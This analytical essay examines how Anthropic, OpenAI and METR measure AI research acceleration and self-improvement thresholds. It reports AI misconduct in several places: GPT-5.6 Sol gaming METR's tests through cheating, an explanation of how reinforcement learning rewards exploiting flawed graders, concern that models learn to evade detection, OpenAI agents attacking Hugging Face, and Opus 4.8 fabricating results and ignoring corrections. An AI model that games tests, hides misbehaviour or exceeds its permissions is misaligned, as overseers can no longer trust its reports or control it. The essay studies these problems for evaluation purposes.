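Anthropic used to rely on a suite of automated research tasks to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. A model that failed the tasks probably lacked abilities it would need to speed up research much, but one that passed might still be a poor researcher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released on July 24, reports that the model beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. In a task it passed, Opus 5 sped up a piece of low-level code by about 449 times, where 300 times corresponds to 40 hours of human effort.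 It fell short on a compiler task, where it passed 81 per cent of the complex tests against a threshold of 90, and on a forecasting task that the older Opus 4.7 had passed. Anthropic still publishes these results for comparison but no longer uses them to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

Unsurprisingly, this suite stopped being useful early. A computer can easily score a faster program or a lower forecasting error, so reinforcement learning can train for such results directly. Choosing which experiment to run is much harder to score. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that AI speeds up its engineering more than its research judgement.

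Anthropic now relies mostly on its staff's experience to judge whether models could replace its researchers. The most significant factor in the Opus 5 determination was that employees had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to substituting for them, especially the senior ones. Such a judgement can draw on things no benchmark includes. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 gave five examples of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, including fabrication, ignoring corrections and skipping easy checks. Outsiders can at least examine examples like these, which they cannot do with a general impression.

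### The staff survey and METR's review

The Risk Report of February 2026 relied primarily on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could be a drop-in replacement for an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

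Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate result would have been 15 answers of "under 50 per cent" and one non-answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report, so it also wrote an updated version of the review without this objection, but it recommends that readers use the original.

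The survey's answer options were a bigger problem than the miscounted answer. An employee who saw a 45 per cent chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior colleague would have ticked the same box as one who saw a 1 per cent chance. Even if every employee had ticked that box, the result would have been compatible with nearly even odds, which is hardly enough to call a catastrophic risk very low. METR recommends offering an option such as "under 1 per cent" or letting people write in any percentage.

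METR also objected that the survey's title referred to the safety level it was meant to help rule in or out, and that the table containing the main question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could bias the results in one direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. METR's own trials of developer productivity had also made it sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work.

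The argument also had a gap, because AI might greatly accelerate research even if Opus 4.6 could not fully automate it. In METR's example, AI systems write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Progress could then speed up massively without any model replacing the staff.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen no other evidence. METR relied instead on its own evaluations of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use is available only after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release a model, and it never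 becomes available for a model that is only used inside the company.

### Combining many benchmarks into one index

To judge the pace of progress, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. The index turns a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Simply averaging the results would not work well, because models take different sets of tests and some tests are much harder than others. The index instead relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. In its usual form, the method assumes that a model of ability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, will get

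$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer then looks for the abilities, difficulties and values of a that together best reproduce all the actual scores.

Suppose that a is 0.1 and a model improves from 150 to 160. Its expected score rises from 27 to 50 per cent on a benchmark of difficulty 160, but only from 98 to 99 per cent on one of difficulty 110. The easier benchmark has saturated, so it gives little evidence of the improvement. The index can therefore keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate, provided that someone keeps adding harder ones.

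The scale has no natural zero, so Anthropic sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130. Opus 5 scores 162.1 on 40 benchmarks, and Claude Mythos 5 scores 161.3 on 67. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic fits the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. This gives Opus 5 a range of 158.0 to 167.3, so its 0.8-point lead over Mythos 5 is too small to be meaningful.

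Changing the index's zero or the size of a point would not affect whether progress has doubled, because the ratio of two slopes would stay the same. The formula does matter, because Anthropic defines doubling in terms of effective scaleup, and the slope of the index measures that only if a point stands for about the same multiple of effective scaleup at 160 as at 130. The fairly straight historical trend makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. A company could also steepen the slope without making better models, by giving newer ones larger token budgets or better harnesses on the same benchmarks. Since Anthropic uses internal results, outsiders cannot recompute its index from Epoch's public one.

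A single number can also hide differences that matter for research. Anthropic gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a campaign to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 made two attempts. It produced 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other, because it kept getting stuck verifying its own work. Three runs are very few, but Opus 5, which has the nominally higher index, did worse in both attempts.

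### How the time window decides the verdict

The index gives a level for each model, and turning levels into a pace requires a period of time. Suppose that the index normally rises by 13.6 points a year, and that a new training method gives one model an extra 5.8 points, once. Over a window of T years that includes the jump, the pace relative to normal is

$$\frac{13.6\,T+5.8}{13.6\,T}=1+\frac{5.8}{13.6\,T}.$$

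Over two months, a normal rise would be about 2.3 points and the actual rise is about 8.1, so progress looks 3.6 times as fast as usual. Over a year, a normal rise would be 13.6 points and the actual rise is 19.4, so progress looks only 1.4 times as fast. The same jump counts as a doubling of the rate of progress only if the window is shorter than about five months.

Anthropic's policy leans towards measuring progress over a long window. Its definition compares one year with two, its fastest past rate has to cover at least three model generations, and its determination for Opus 5 refers to a "sustained" doubling. This keeps the company from raising the alarm over a single good model, but it also makes the company slower to recognize a real acceleration. If the pace doubled and Anthropic waited a full year to be sure, its models would have made as much progress in that year as they previously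 made in two. The policy partly allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes, but it doesn't specify how much recent data is enough to expect one.

Noise also affects short windows more. The range for Opus 5 is 9.3 points wide, which is about eight months of progress at 13.6 points a year. The error in a comparison between two models may be smaller, since both are scored on many of the same benchmarks, but a slope measured over two months would still be very unreliable.

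Anthropic has already had to make such a judgement. Claude Mythos Preview scored above the earlier trend, which Anthropic treats as a change in slope. Opus 5 is also above the trend, although Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on it. Anthropic does not think Opus 5 marks a further acceleration, but it calls the evidence inconclusive. It calculates the change in slope from frontier models only and leaves out Opus 5, even though Opus 5 has nominally the highest score so far. Including Opus 5 would probably make little difference, because it leads by only 0.8 points. Still, another team could reasonably have included it or started the new trend at a different model.

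### Who or what caused the speed-up

Even a clear doubling would cross the threshold only if automated research plausibly caused much of it. *Autonomy Threat Models*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, lists four reasons why Anthropic did not attribute that model's acceleration to AI. The company had interviewed the people involved and traced the gains to specific advances by human researchers. The slope reflected the work that went into building the model, not what the model would later contribute. Some early claims of large research gains due to AI had not held up on investigation. A productivity uplift of about four times was well below the amount needed to double the pace of progress. According to *Section 2*, from the same summary, Anthropic was less confident in this determination than it had been for any earlier model.

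The point about building the model is correct, but it also means that any research speedup from Mythos Preview would appear in its successors' scores, so the slope always lags behind the AI that causes it. The productivity argument is weaker. Greenblatt's formula converts a fourfold labor acceleration into 1.75 times the progress, or about 2.1 times with the highest labor exponent he considers plausible. Whether a fourfold acceleration is well below the threshold therefore depends on an exponent that nobody knows. Greenblatt's own estimate of the uplift is much lower, and it supports Anthropic's conclusion better than the company's figure does.

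Interviews can identify who had an idea, but they are less good at showing how much longer it would have taken to work without AI. For example, a researcher may think of a better training method, then have AI agents write the code and run a hundred experiments that would have taken a human team a year. People interviewed later would naturally credit the researcher.

Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to work out how much of the acceleration is due to AI, because computing power and AI labor can each make the other more useful. Suppose a company's index normally rises by 14 points a year. If the company buys more computing power for reinforcement learning, the index rises by 18. If it instead has AIs build many new training environments, the index rises by 16, because it lacks the computing power to use most of them. If it does both, the index rises by 28, twice the normal amount.

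The share of the extra 14 points due to AI labor depends on whether AI or the additional computing power is counted first. The AI-built environments add 2 points without the additional computing power and 10 points with it (from 18 to 28). AI therefore accounts for one seventh of the speed-up if it is counted first and five sevenths if it is counted second. Averaging the two results gives 6 points, but no fact about the company makes that answer right. The policy's phrase "substantially attributable" could fit either result. Real companies also change more than two things at once, and they can't rerun a year of research without the AI for comparison.

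It is also unclear whether building environments counts as automating research or engineering. The policy contrasts automation with increases in computing power, and an AI that generates and grades millions of training attempts is in some ways both. Greenblatt's labor measure has a similar baseline problem. A measure of overall progress would include the contribution of an AI that mass-produces environments, but the attribution clause still requires deciding whether that contribution counts as automation.

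### Determinations since July 2026

Anthropic determined that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold by either route. Besides the staff's experience and the index, it cited internal measures of productivity and of how much of its research output involves AI. These showed a meaningful acceleration, but less than a sustained doubling due to AI, and no sudden change when employees began using Opus 5. Anthropic publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot verify much of this evidence.

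In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again concluded that the pace of progress had not doubled, SiliconANGLE reported. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as being "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer detect capability gains. The report also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which Anthropic has no current plans to release.

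The remaining measures give very different results for Model 2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that it is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, which he takes to be about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for Mythos Preview. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it many general skills. If so, an index of general capability would understate the abilities of the model that matters most for automating research. Model 2 will also lack the evidence from public use that reassured METR about Opus 4.6.

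Anthropic also has an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". The index stood at 26 per cent in August 2026. This share doesn't translate directly into speed. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the work AI leads was not what held research up. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so an error in how they judge AI work could affect the whole series. Changing the rating model could also move the index even if the research had not changed.

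### The case for keeping the threshold

Despite these difficulties, a doubled pace of progress is close to what people worry about. If AI systems make AI improve much faster, other dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them, which is Anthropic's stated reason for concentrating on AI research. Unlike a test score, the pace of progress can't saturate while the danger is still some way off, although the benchmarks used to estimate it can. The threshold also covers routes to acceleration that a measure of staff productivity would miss.

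Anthropic's frequent revisions are partly a sign that it takes the wording seriously. Each one came with a public changelog, and the April clarification addressed a real ambiguity. Mowshowitz finds the newest wording harder to parse but acceptable. He worries about what happens when a model technically crosses a threshold. If the model seems harmless, he expects Anthropic or any other leading company to change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects them to act on a model that is obviously dangerous even if it technically falls short. This approach may produce sensible decisions for a while, but it gives up much of the value of agreeing on a rule before anyone has a release to delay.

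Anthropic's threshold needs an earlier indicator alongside it because it takes a year to confirm and the cause of the speed-up is open to dispute. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards. METR suggests tracking how quickly algorithms become more efficient and how much a company spends on each research input. Neither figure would establish what caused a speed-up, but a company could have both well before the doubling was beyond dispute, and could bring in an outside reviewer at that point.

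## OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its highest level for AI research at a fivefold speed-up, whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubled pace of progress. This version of the framework dates from April 15, 2025. OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 but does not appear to have published a new version by late November. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still assesses models against the High and Critical levels, so the 2025 definitions of both seem to be the latest public ones.

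### High: an engineer for every researcher

A model reaches the High threshold if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers had in 2024. A model at this level requires tighter security. According to the framework, reaching High suggests that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and OpenAI should by then have made significant progress on the safety work it would need at the Critical threshold.

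GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that is rated High for AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach that threshold. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi, 2026), lists the five tests behind the rating. The model has to find out why OpenAI experiments failed, write faster low-level code, train a small language model more quickly, improve an already trained model within a fixed budget, and compete in machine-learning contests. Research engineers do all of these things, but none of the tests measures how much more OpenAI's researchers get done than in 2024.

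A staff survey comes closer to the definition. For its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. By that estimate, a team of ten would be as well off with six people and agents as with ten people and no agents, so each of the six has in effect gained two thirds of a colleague. That is close to an assistant each, although the answers are guesses and the question compares agents with today's alternatives rather than those available in 2024.

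The definition also doesn't mention cost. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Greenblatt's measure and Anthropic's substitution test both limit what the AI may cost.

Outside evidence is more limited and less favorable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for an employee. This doesn't refute the High rating, because Epoch's work differs from OpenAI's and an assistant can be very useful without being able to do the job alone.

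### Critical: a superhuman agent or a fivefold pace

The Critical threshold covers a model capable of recursive self-improvement, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research. The framework treats either of two indicators as a sign of this capability. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that causes a "generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months".

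If a model meets either one, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The halt need not last long. The framework has the same rule for cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale with a Critical rating in that category.

The two indicators don't quite match the idea they define. A model could reach the Critical threshold by speeding up progress to five times the 2024 pace while people still chose the experiments, so research would not be fully automated. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", but that statement doesn't by itself rule out Critical.

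The framework's example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3, both reasoning models. It gives four weeks as the sped-up time, which implies 20 weeks at the normal pace. OpenAI released the full o1 on December 5, 2024 and o3 on April 16, 2025, 19 weeks apart, so it probably counted from release to release. But it had previewed o1 in September and o3 on December 20, and those previews were only 14 weeks apart. Most of the 19 weeks between releases also fell in 2025, although the baseline is supposed to be 2024.

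Using reasoning models as the example makes a generation easier to produce, because a company can take an existing pretrained network, do more reinforcement learning and release the result as a new model. According to the framework, advances in reasoning can bring new capabilities with less training than before. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and launched GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later. If GPT-6.2 Astra counts as a new generation, OpenAI is moving at nearly twice the pace in its example, but if it is only a minor update, the next generation has not yet arrived.

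The framework doesn't name a unit for deciding whether two steps represent equivalent progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an obvious candidate. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. At Epoch's rate, a 20-week generation adds about 5.4 points. To reach Critical, OpenAI would have to gain that much every four weeks, or 70 points a year.

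On this reading, the lagging indicator is far from being met, because 16.4 is only about 1.2 times 14. But the index may be the wrong measure. Mowshowitz points out that it shows very little difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which OpenAI placed on opposite sides of the High threshold.

"Several months" could mean three, enough for about three four-week generations, or six, enough for about six. The framework also says "sustainably" but doesn't specify whether an interruption would restart the count. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A pause of that length would stretch one four-week generation to six weeks and cut the pace from five times normal to 3.3, although the AI would be just as capable of speeding up research as before.

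**Superhuman** could mean better than an average OpenAI researcher, the best one or a whole team. Greenblatt's definition of an AI that dominates top human experts specifies the range of tasks, the speed, the cost and which AI tools the experts may use. OpenAI's phrase leaves all of these open, as well as how much test-time compute the agent may use.

It also matters which parts of research count, because agents do some parts much better than others. In OpenAI's second report, they succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code to run and serve models. An agent could be far better than any person at half of a research scientist's job and remain unreliable at the rest. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in Business Today's *‘No one is prepared for the consequences’* that as AI surpasses people on more axes, "it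 is becoming increasingly difficult to understand exactly how capable it is".

### The case that the red line comes too late

A May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that both indicators come too late. It argues that the leading indicator leaves no time to act, because by then an AI already does research better than the best people. For the lagging indicator, it takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that the pace of progress jumps to five times normal and stays there. On those assumptions, the company would make what the post calls roughly three years of progress before it had to stop.

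Strictly, the total is two and a half years, since six months at five times the pace is equivalent to 30 months. It falls to 15 months if "several" means three, and rises to 45 months if the pace doubles again halfway through the six months. According to the post, the pace is expected to keep increasing.

The post contrasts this with Anthropic's twofold threshold. The two thresholds are closer than they look from the multiples alone, because a doubled pace that takes a year to confirm will already have produced 24 months of progress. If the pace rose gradually, it would still reach Anthropic's twofold threshold before the fivefold one.

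The post also goes too far in calling OpenAI's threshold hardly falsifiable. It cites Epoch's estimate of how long pretraining algorithms take to double in efficiency, which has a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that such uncertainty might already hide a fivefold acceleration. But dividing both ends by five gives 0.9 to 2.9 months, which is entirely below the original interval, while dividing by two gives 2.3 to 7.2 months, which overlaps with it. With data this rough, a fivefold change would be visible and a twofold change might not be, so OpenAI's high bar gives some certainty but delays detection. However, a few months of data would give wider intervals than Epoch's, and the post is right that researchers measure gains from reinforcement learning even less precisely.

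Its objection to self-certification is stronger, because self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, with oversight from a board committee. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably capable model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the competitor.

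OpenAI has since given some outside organizations access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes the company's work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. That is a real change, but those subjects do not include whether a model has reached a self-improvement level.

### A two-month time horizon instead

The post proposes a halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that is accepted at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The post projected that models would reach this threshold in about two years if time horizons doubled every 3.5 months.

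This would be a clear improvement because it sets a number in advance and an independent body could do the measuring. The author concedes that two months is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps too permissive.

The two-month threshold is ambiguous because it could refer to working time or calendar time. Two months of work at 40 hours a week is about 350 hours, while two calendar months are about 1,460. The difference is slightly more than two doublings, so at the post's doubling rate, the halt would come seven months earlier if the threshold means working time. The proposal also needs a token budget and a harness, and somebody would have to assemble tasks that take people months.

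Unlike OpenAI's lagging indicator, a horizon also doesn't measure how much a model speeds up research. An AI that mass-produces training environments could double the pace of research even if it failed every two-month project it attempted. A model that completes half of such projects might speed up research very little if the company lacks the computing power to run its experiments. The proposal is still easier to check than the lagging indicator.

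### A research intern and 3.1 agent-workdays

OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on September 6, announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. According to the second report, agents completed on their own 35 per cent of tasks estimated at four to eight hours in October, up from 13 per cent in March. The first report found that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks of that length. An intern may need that much help, but the definition places it well below a superhuman research scientist, partly because someone else defines its tasks.

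The September report also gives a figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so the figure doesn't measure how much work agents get done, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes it as agents doing three days' work for every one that researchers do. A single agent that runs around the clock uses three agent-workdays a day, whether or not it solves a problem. Ten agents that each try to fix the same bug for eight hours use ten, even if only one of them succeeds.

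Reasoning models make the figure especially hard to interpret. Letting a model think for longer raises it even if the answers don't improve, and using a faster model for the same work lowers it. By the autumn the figure had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to the Russian report, but the internal capabilities index had not risen as sharply.

Such numbers can't show whether either indicator of Critical has been met. The leading indicator is how good an agent is compared with people, and the lagging one is how soon the next generation arrives. In its second report, OpenAI classes coding agents as an input to research, alongside data, human labor and computing power, and in its first it warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with its usage metrics. For instance, researchers ran more experiments each in August than in any other month since January 2025, but the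 company's computing power had also grown significantly. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

Information about who had the ideas is more useful for judging the leading indicator. According to the Russian report, researchers credited the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra mostly to people, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

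### What qualitative wording is good for

Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI self-improvement are somewhat more detailed than OpenAI's. The February 2025 version of its framework, since revised, had one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate, and another for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. The five-year baseline depends less on the dates of two particular releases than OpenAI's does, and "any team" at a similar cost is easier to test than OpenAI's "superhuman". But "substantially" is about as open to judgement as OpenAI's "generational".

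Some of this vagueness is reasonable because qualitative wording still applies when training methods change. If OpenAI had defined a generation in 2023 as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the definition might have missed the step from o1 to o3. A threshold tied to a benchmark score would have needed a new number whenever models outgrew the benchmark. OpenAI could apply the High level to o3 in April 2025 and to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and could apply it equally well to a model trained in a way nobody has tried yet.

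That flexibility is most useful when the company publishes, for each model, the tests and judgements it currently uses in place of the threshold's wording. OpenAI did this for High in November. The same system card has headings for evaluations of Critical biological and cybersecurity capabilities, but its headings for self-improvement evaluations cover only High. The framework's criteria require a tracked category to be measurable, and OpenAI has not yet shown publicly how it would measure self-improvement at Critical, the level that would halt development.

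## METR's time horizon and the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It first measured the model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. The result was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of these values robust, and it relied on other evidence to conclude that the model fell short of the Critical level for self-improvement.

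People quote time horizons more than almost any other measure of AI progress, and the LessWrong critic of OpenAI's threshold wanted to use one as a red line. The measure has advantages over both companies' thresholds because an outside body publishes the method and most of the numbers. But it depends on several choices that any threshold based on it would have to fix in advance.

### From human times to a curve

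METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as quickly as they can. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates.

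These people start each task with little background, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

METR then gives the model a harness, adjusts the setup on a small practice set, and has the model attempt each task in the main set six to eight times. Every attempt either passes or fails. Models pass less often as tasks get longer, and a logistic curve summarises the decline. The equation that METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling is equivalent to

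$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b},$$

where p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t. A computer finds the values of h and b that best fit the passes and failures. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The other number, b, is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) reports a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes on its original suite of tasks. METR put the model's 80 per cent horizon on that suite at 27 minutes. Setting p to 0.8 in the equation gives

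$$\left(\frac{27}{289}\right)^b=\frac{1}{4},\qquad b=\frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)}\approx 0.58.$$

That curve is shallow, with predicted success falling only from about 71 per cent on one-hour tasks to about 43 per cent on eight-hour tasks.

One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), explains that a time horizon is an amount of serial human labor. The name can be misread as how long an AI can work by itself, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A task's length also counts only if the work can't easily be split up, so METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

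### Fifty per cent or eighty

Because the curve is so shallow, the 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.5 is nearly 11 times its 80 per cent horizon. The effect of a safety rule that began at "eight hours" would therefore depend heavily on which success rate it used. METR estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, and with a curve of the same shape, the rule would take effect about 15 months later at 80 per cent than at 50 per cent.

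A higher success rate would be more relevant to a company that wants to leave an AI unsupervised, but harder to measure. On the same curve, Opus 4.5's 99 per cent horizon is about seven seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at that rate because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

A lower success rate seems to suit attackers, who can try again, but the horizon doesn't show how much retrying would help them. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on that last group, its average success rate would be 50 per cent, but it would solve only about two thirds of all the tasks even with eight attempts at each. A model with an even chance on every task would have the same average but would solve over 99 per cent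 of them with eight attempts at each. The two models would have similar horizons but pose quite different risks.

### Too few long tasks

The curve is least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for strong models. METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours. In a progress report covering February, METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated, and since May it has warned on its results page that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

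Because there are so few long tasks, the short ones have a surprising influence on the estimated horizon. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, and fitted the curve again. The 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it crossed 50 per cent at a longer task length. The 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

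METR had also mistakenly flattened the curves by penalizing steep ones in its fitting procedure, a common statistical technique called regularization. This raised the 50 per cent horizons of strong models. Correcting the mistake in March 2026 cut recent models' values by up to 20 per cent.

Reasonable measurement choices can change a horizon more than the mistake did. About 15 per cent of METR's tasks are public. Without them, the horizon of Opus 4.6 drops from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. A rule with an eight-hour threshold would apply to Opus 4.6 if METR used the full suite, but not if it used only the private tasks. The human completion times are also noisy, and METR's rough attempts to correct for this lowered the model's horizon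 on the full suite by about a third.

The choice of tasks is probably the largest source of uncertainty. When METR replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the current one, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the best models were advancing in 2025. A developer that trained heavily on similar tasks could have raised its model's measured horizon a lot with a fairly narrow improvement.

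Errors of a factor of two can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold, but they are too small to cast doubt on the overall trend. On the January figures, the horizon grew about ninetyfold, from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5.

### One model, three values

METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run on its simplest harness. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, but this time it also calculated the time horizon under two other rules.

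| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest value puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest value is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, not far from the two-month red line if that refers to working time.

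METR doesn't explain why the model cheated so often, but reinforcement learning can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. Suppose four of a model's 16 attempts at a programming task pass the automatic tests, three by solving the task and one by exploiting a flaw in the tests. The grader gives all four the same score, so training reinforces the cheat as strongly as each real solution.

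If every honest attempt at a harder task fails, the cheat is the only attempt that scores 1. The average is then one sixteenth, and the weights (each score minus the average) are about +0.94 for the cheat and −0.06 for each honest attempt, so the model learns only to cheat. The incentive to cheat would be strongest on long, difficult tasks, which are also the tasks that determine a strong model's time horizon.

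Developers can repair the tests and penalise the cheating they find, but if they miss some of it, the penalty may favour cheating that is harder to notice. METR similarly worries that later models might show fewer bad tendencies because they have learned to evade detection. Undetected cheating would then count as success and raise the time horizon. METR also thinks that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two competent teams could get different time horizons for the same model.

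### What each scoring rule assumes

Under METR's usual rule, any task on which the model cheated counts as a failure. An employer might reasonably score it this way, because a program that only passes the tests is useless. But a model may cheat on a task that it could have done properly, because training made the shortcut more likely. If a safety threshold used this rule, a model capable of exceeding the threshold could stay below it because it cheated often.

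**Discarding** the attempts is closer to Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, which excludes outputs that aren't directed at the task. It assumes that the model would have done as well on the discarded attempts as on the rest. That is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining attempts will then be easier than average. Discarding also left METR with no attempts on several of its most informative long tasks, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

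**Success** would be the right score if the model could have done every task it cheated on honestly, or if beating the grader required the same abilities as the task. The second condition might partly hold in a cybersecurity test, since finding a flaw in someone's software is close to what the test measures. It's much less plausible for a machine learning task, where defeating the scoring doesn't show whether the model can train a better network.

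Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task eight times, with two honest successes, two honest failures and four cheats. Its success rate is 25 per cent if cheats count as failures, 50 per cent if METR discards them and 75 per cent if they count as successes. Three separate curves through these points, each as shallow as the one for Opus 4.5, give horizons of about 2.4, 16 and 105 hours, so a threefold difference in the success rate produces a more than fortyfold difference in the horizon.

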